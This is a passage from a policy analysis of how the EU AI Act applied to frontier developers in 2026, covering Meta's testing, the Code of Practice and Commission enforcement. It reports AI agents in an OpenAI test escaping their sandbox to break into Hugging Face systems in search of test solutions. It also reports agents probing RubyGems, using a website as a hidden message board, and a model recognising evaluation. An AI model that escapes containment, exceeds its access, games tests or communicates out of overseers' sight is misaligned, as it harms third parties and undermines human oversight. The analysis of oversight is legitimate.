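Meta involves outside experts in its tests "where appropriate", so a model could go through the company's whole process without an independent evaluator. The Code requires outside evaluation except in cases it specifies.

In practice, Meta has used at least one outside evaluator. According to Social9's *Meta Launches Muse Spark*, Apollo Research tested the first Muse Spark and found that it often recognised when it was being evaluated. Such findings make outside testing useful, but one evaluator's work on one model doesn't amount to a policy, and it provides little information about the risks from cyberattacks or pathogens.

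Meta has a good legal argument for testing internally, because a recital to the Act allows this as an alternative to external testing. The Commission has also promised to consider that the field of external evaluators is still developing. Meta would then have to show that its own testers are skilled and independent enough. It already keeps some dangerous-capability tests away from the teams that train its models, which helps prevent overfitting but does less to address the concern that a company will judge its own product too kindly.

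Meta also points out that anyone can examine a model whose weights it publishes. This is an unconvincing substitute for evaluation before release, because Meta can't take the weights back if an outside researcher finds something dangerous.

### A Model Report for the AI Office

Meta publishes a "preparedness report" when it releases a frontier model. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* contains the results for Meta's three risk areas, the reasons for the release and a section on the security of the weights. Such a report gives the public more information than a summary, which is the most the Code requires providers to publish.

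The AI Office may get less information from Meta than the Code would require. Meta redacts trade secrets from its reports, and its framework doesn't mention the AI Office. In the framework, Meta promises "relevant authorities" a summary of risks from internal use, but only "as appropriate". It doesn't promise random samples of the model's answers, the conditions under which the safety argument would fail, or an update every six months.

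Article 55 doesn't require a document called a Model Report, so Meta doesn't have to use the Code's format. It could close this gap more easily than the other two, by sending the AI Office an unredacted version of its own report with the missing parts added. The Commission has to protect trade secrets, so confidentiality would be a poor reason to refuse.

### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral signed the whole Code, although it was among the European companies that had asked for a two-year delay of the Act. The safety chapter applies to Mistral only if one of its models has systemic risk, and Epoch AI's estimate of Mistral Large's training compute is too close to the threshold to tell whether that model does. If Mistral's models are below the threshold, signing the chapter requires little of the company for now.

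DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu are not on the Commission's list. The list doesn't show why, and their absence isn't evidence that they break the law. If DeepSeek's V4-Pro is below the compute threshold and the Commission doesn't designate it, DeepSeek has only the lighter duties of Article 53.

Meta can start a gap analysis from its detailed framework, but the Future of Life Institute found no public framework for DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud in its 2025 comparison. If either company has a model with systemic risk, it would have to build most of its risk management before a gap analysis, unless it has an unpublished framework.

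## The Hugging Face break-in and the first enforcement steps

Until the Commission's enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, the AI Office had few means of forcing providers to comply, whether or not they had signed the Code. The Hugging Face break-in, which became the first test of those powers, had happened a few weeks earlier.

### The break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. Agents in the test escaped from their sandbox and broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data sets. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the attack began on 9 July and the agents were looking for the solutions to the test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack.

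Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's August technical report dates the company's own discovery to 20 July. The next day, OpenAI publicly admitted that its models were responsible, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

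Anthropic then searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. It announced this on 30 July, three days before the Commission's powers began.

### What OpenAI told the AI Office

If the break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach and the Act covered the models, OpenAI's deadline for reporting it under the Code was Saturday 25 July, five days after its discovery on 20 July.

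OpenAI seems to have met the five-day deadline. On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. For OpenAI, this presumably means by 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The notice would have been late only if OpenAI had reason to suspect its own agents before that disclosure on 16 July.

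It is less clear whether the notice contained everything the Code requires of a first report. A quick call before a press release, for example, might leave some of it out. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, but neither the report nor its date is public.

OpenAI did not report two other incidents. In May, its agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers disclosed this in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. In the other incident, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" rather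 narrowly.

The text of the Act partly supports that reading. Its definition lists harms that have happened, such as a death or serious damage to property, and neither incident is known to have caused one. On the same reading, the Hugging Face break-in is borderline, because nobody was hurt and the damage seems to have been limited. The best argument that OpenAI had to report it is based on the Code's separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

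The two unreported incidents can still matter under the Code, because a near miss can be a reason to reassess the Framework. If agents use someone else's website as a message board, the company's containment or monitoring probably isn't working as intended.

### Was a model under test covered?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, calls the break-in the most consequential AI security incident to date, but concludes that it likely falls outside the reporting duty because of this exemption. Herbosch and Bastians, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), take the opposite view of this incident but warn that companies may not have to report future ones.

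The strongest argument that the Act applied is that OpenAI was already selling one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, points out that the model is available in Europe and that its provider has to secure it and report serious incidents. The exemption doesn't cover tests of a model already on the market. DW reported that GPT-5.6 had launched earlier in July, and the attack began on 9 July. If the launch came a few days after the escape, OpenAI could claim the exemption for the test itself. But GPT-5.6 was on the market by 20 July, when the company had to decide whether to report.

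OpenAI would have a better case for any model in the test that it had not yet released. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real systems. However, the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and that definition fits a planned field trial much better than an escape. The Commission could also argue that the unreleased model came from the same pre-training run as a released one, which would make them one model under its guidelines, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

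A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* made a different argument. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

This is a sensible place for a regulator to draw the line, but the wording of the Act gives it little support. For general-purpose models, the test in Article 2(1) is whether the provider places the model on the EU market, with no mention of where its effects are felt. The statement also fits poorly with the Commission's guidelines, under which the Article 55 duties begin long before release. A company whose model misbehaves without leaving the laboratory could now quote the official in its defence. Punto Informatico says the broad reading could lead to the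 first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

### The powers, from questions to fines

The Commission's mildest formal power, under Article 91, is to request the documents and information it needs to check whether a provider complies (European Commission, *Article 91*). According to Mondaq, each request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information wanted and a deadline, and must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is sent.

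If the answers aren't enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. This matters in a case like OpenAI's because a company can only report what it knows about its agents' actions.

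Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article expressly allows the Commission to require compliance with Articles 53 and 54, but that provision doesn't mention Article 55. The Commission therefore probably has to evaluate a model before it can make the provider improve its safety testing or containment.

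Article 93 also allows a settlement. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to take certain measures, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, fails to answer a request, gives misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure under Article 93. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

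OpenAI's duties under Article 55 already applied in July 2026, but the power to fine only took effect on 2 August. If the company broke a duty in July and fixed the problem by August, it could argue that a fine would be retroactive. A failure that continued after 2 August, such as a sandbox that still leaks or a required incident report that OpenAI still hasn't filed, would be easier to penalise.

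Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness, so the Commission probably cannot fine Meta over Llama 3.1 405B yet. The later deadline could apply to GPT-5.6 only if it shares a pre-training run with a model released before August 2025, and OpenAI does not appear to have claimed that it does.

### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used Article 91 in late August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives 24 August. The later date cannot be right, because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview published on Wednesday 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Monday 24 August fits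 her statement.

One of the two sets of questions concerned copyright and training data. It went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests.

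The other set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned safety and security. Mätzler describes it as additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Euractiv gives the subjects:

- how the company protects its models and the buildings and machines they run on, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them
- how much access outside evaluators get, and what the company does with their recommendations
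- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

Virkkunen didn't name the recipients at first. She said only that the Commission had not sent the request to every provider, because it was already in close dialogue with some of them. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients.

The Code covers all three subjects in much more detail than Article 55 does. It requires outside testing of very capable models, with exceptions, while a recital of the Act also accepts internal testing. Virkkunen later described outside testing of these models as an obligation under the Act itself. Meta, which has not signed the Code, could use this difference to defend relying on internal testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have little room to do so because they have signed it.

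The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company that doesn't answer a simple request faces a fine only after the Commission repeats the request as a formal decision. Euractiv describes the same sequence for the AI Act. Article 101 of the Act allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, but the Commission seems to have chosen the milder procedure.

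### What followed, up to December

The Commission's public statements soon became sharper. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was also building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this.

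On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped control. According to the European Commission, the experts also discussed recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better ones) and how well people can monitor what models do. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

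Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. The only formal step known at that point was the request for information, though "investigating" is fair in the everyday sense of the word.

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on Friday 6 November, this time asking how many incidents there had been, which of them had taken place in Europe and which models had caused them. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon about the new questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had answered the first requests, and the AI Office was still analysing their replies.

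Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. This is a serious problem because the reporting deadline starts only when a company knows of or suspects an incident. A company with poor monitoring can meet every deadline because it rarely finds anything to report. The August question about monitoring may therefore be more important than the one about incidents.

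By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a fine, and it had not publicly found that any provider had broken the rules on general-purpose models. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that information requests always come first and that formal investigations could follow.

### Staff, experts and tip-offs

Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before enforcement began, which is consistent with the later report of 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The unit's staff have to read the replies to the safety questions, the Frameworks, the Model Reports and the incident reports, and some of them presumably also have to set up the new test environments. The companies they supervise can assign far more engineers to a single incident. OpenAI's test alone involved hundreds of agents, so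 even reading a sample of the logs would take the unit a long time.

Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model.

The scientific panel adds 60 experts, most of them academics, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is his deputy. The panel can send alerts and ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* says that a request for information needs the support of at least a third of the members, or 20 people. An alert needs a simple majority. The panel is probably better at judging what an incident means than at detecting one, since its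 members don't work full-time for the AI Office and can't inspect a company's servers.

Outsiders may be more useful for discovering incidents. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and independent researchers uncovered the RubyGems case. The AI Office now has a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a separate channel for downstream providers. Article 89(2) gives downstream providers a right to complain that the provider of a model they use has broken the Act. A complaint doesn't oblige the Commission to act, but Mondaq notes that a well-supported one can be the factual basis for an inquiry.

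### How firmly should the Commission act?

Advocates of firm action can argue that the Commission would know little if it relied on the companies. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance observed in July that almost everything known about the break-in came from the company responsible for it. The voluntary documents proved insufficient, and OpenAI's apparently narrow idea of a serious incident went unchallenged until September. If the Commission doesn't contest that idea, other providers will probably adopt it. Commercial pressure is another reason for firm action. According to cash.ch, Virkkunen sees a clear danger that companies in a hard global race will release products without enough testing. A company that sees no consequences after the largest known incident has little reason to delay its next release.

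The Commission also has good reasons to be cautious. If it fined OpenAI over the unreleased model and lost in court because of Article 2(8), it would set a precedent against itself on a question that is still open. OpenAI also appears to have reported the break-in within a day or so of discovering it, and a heavy fine after that disclosure could lead other providers to look less carefully for incidents. Companies have also begun to change their practices. OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster reporting in September, and the Commission said it was in contact with leading developers about planned changes to their control techniques.

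A recall would be a particularly poor remedy. The break-in came from a test inside OpenAI, and the company could keep running such tests elsewhere after withdrawing GPT-5.6 from European customers. An order to improve containment would address the cause of the break-in.

The US government's reaction also matters, because both companies are American. It had already accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code, and a first fine against OpenAI could easily become a trade dispute. But etailment points out that the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under another digital law, the Digital Markets Act, in the same month as the break-in. The US government's position is also less simple than in 2025. DW reports that President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems in June 2026, and that OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.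 The US government would find it harder to object to European questions about a model it had wanted to examine first.

The Commission was probably right to begin with questions, but another round would add little if the companies don't know the answers. An evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under Article 92 would let the AI Office test the model without depending on OpenAI's account, and the legal basis is fairly safe because the model has been released. If the evaluation confirmed the concern, OpenAI could offer to improve containment and broaden its definition of what it reports, and the Commission could make both commitments binding without first winning the argument about Article 2(8) in court. The main obstacle is that the AI Office would need a test environment the model can't escape, and in September the Commission was still building one.
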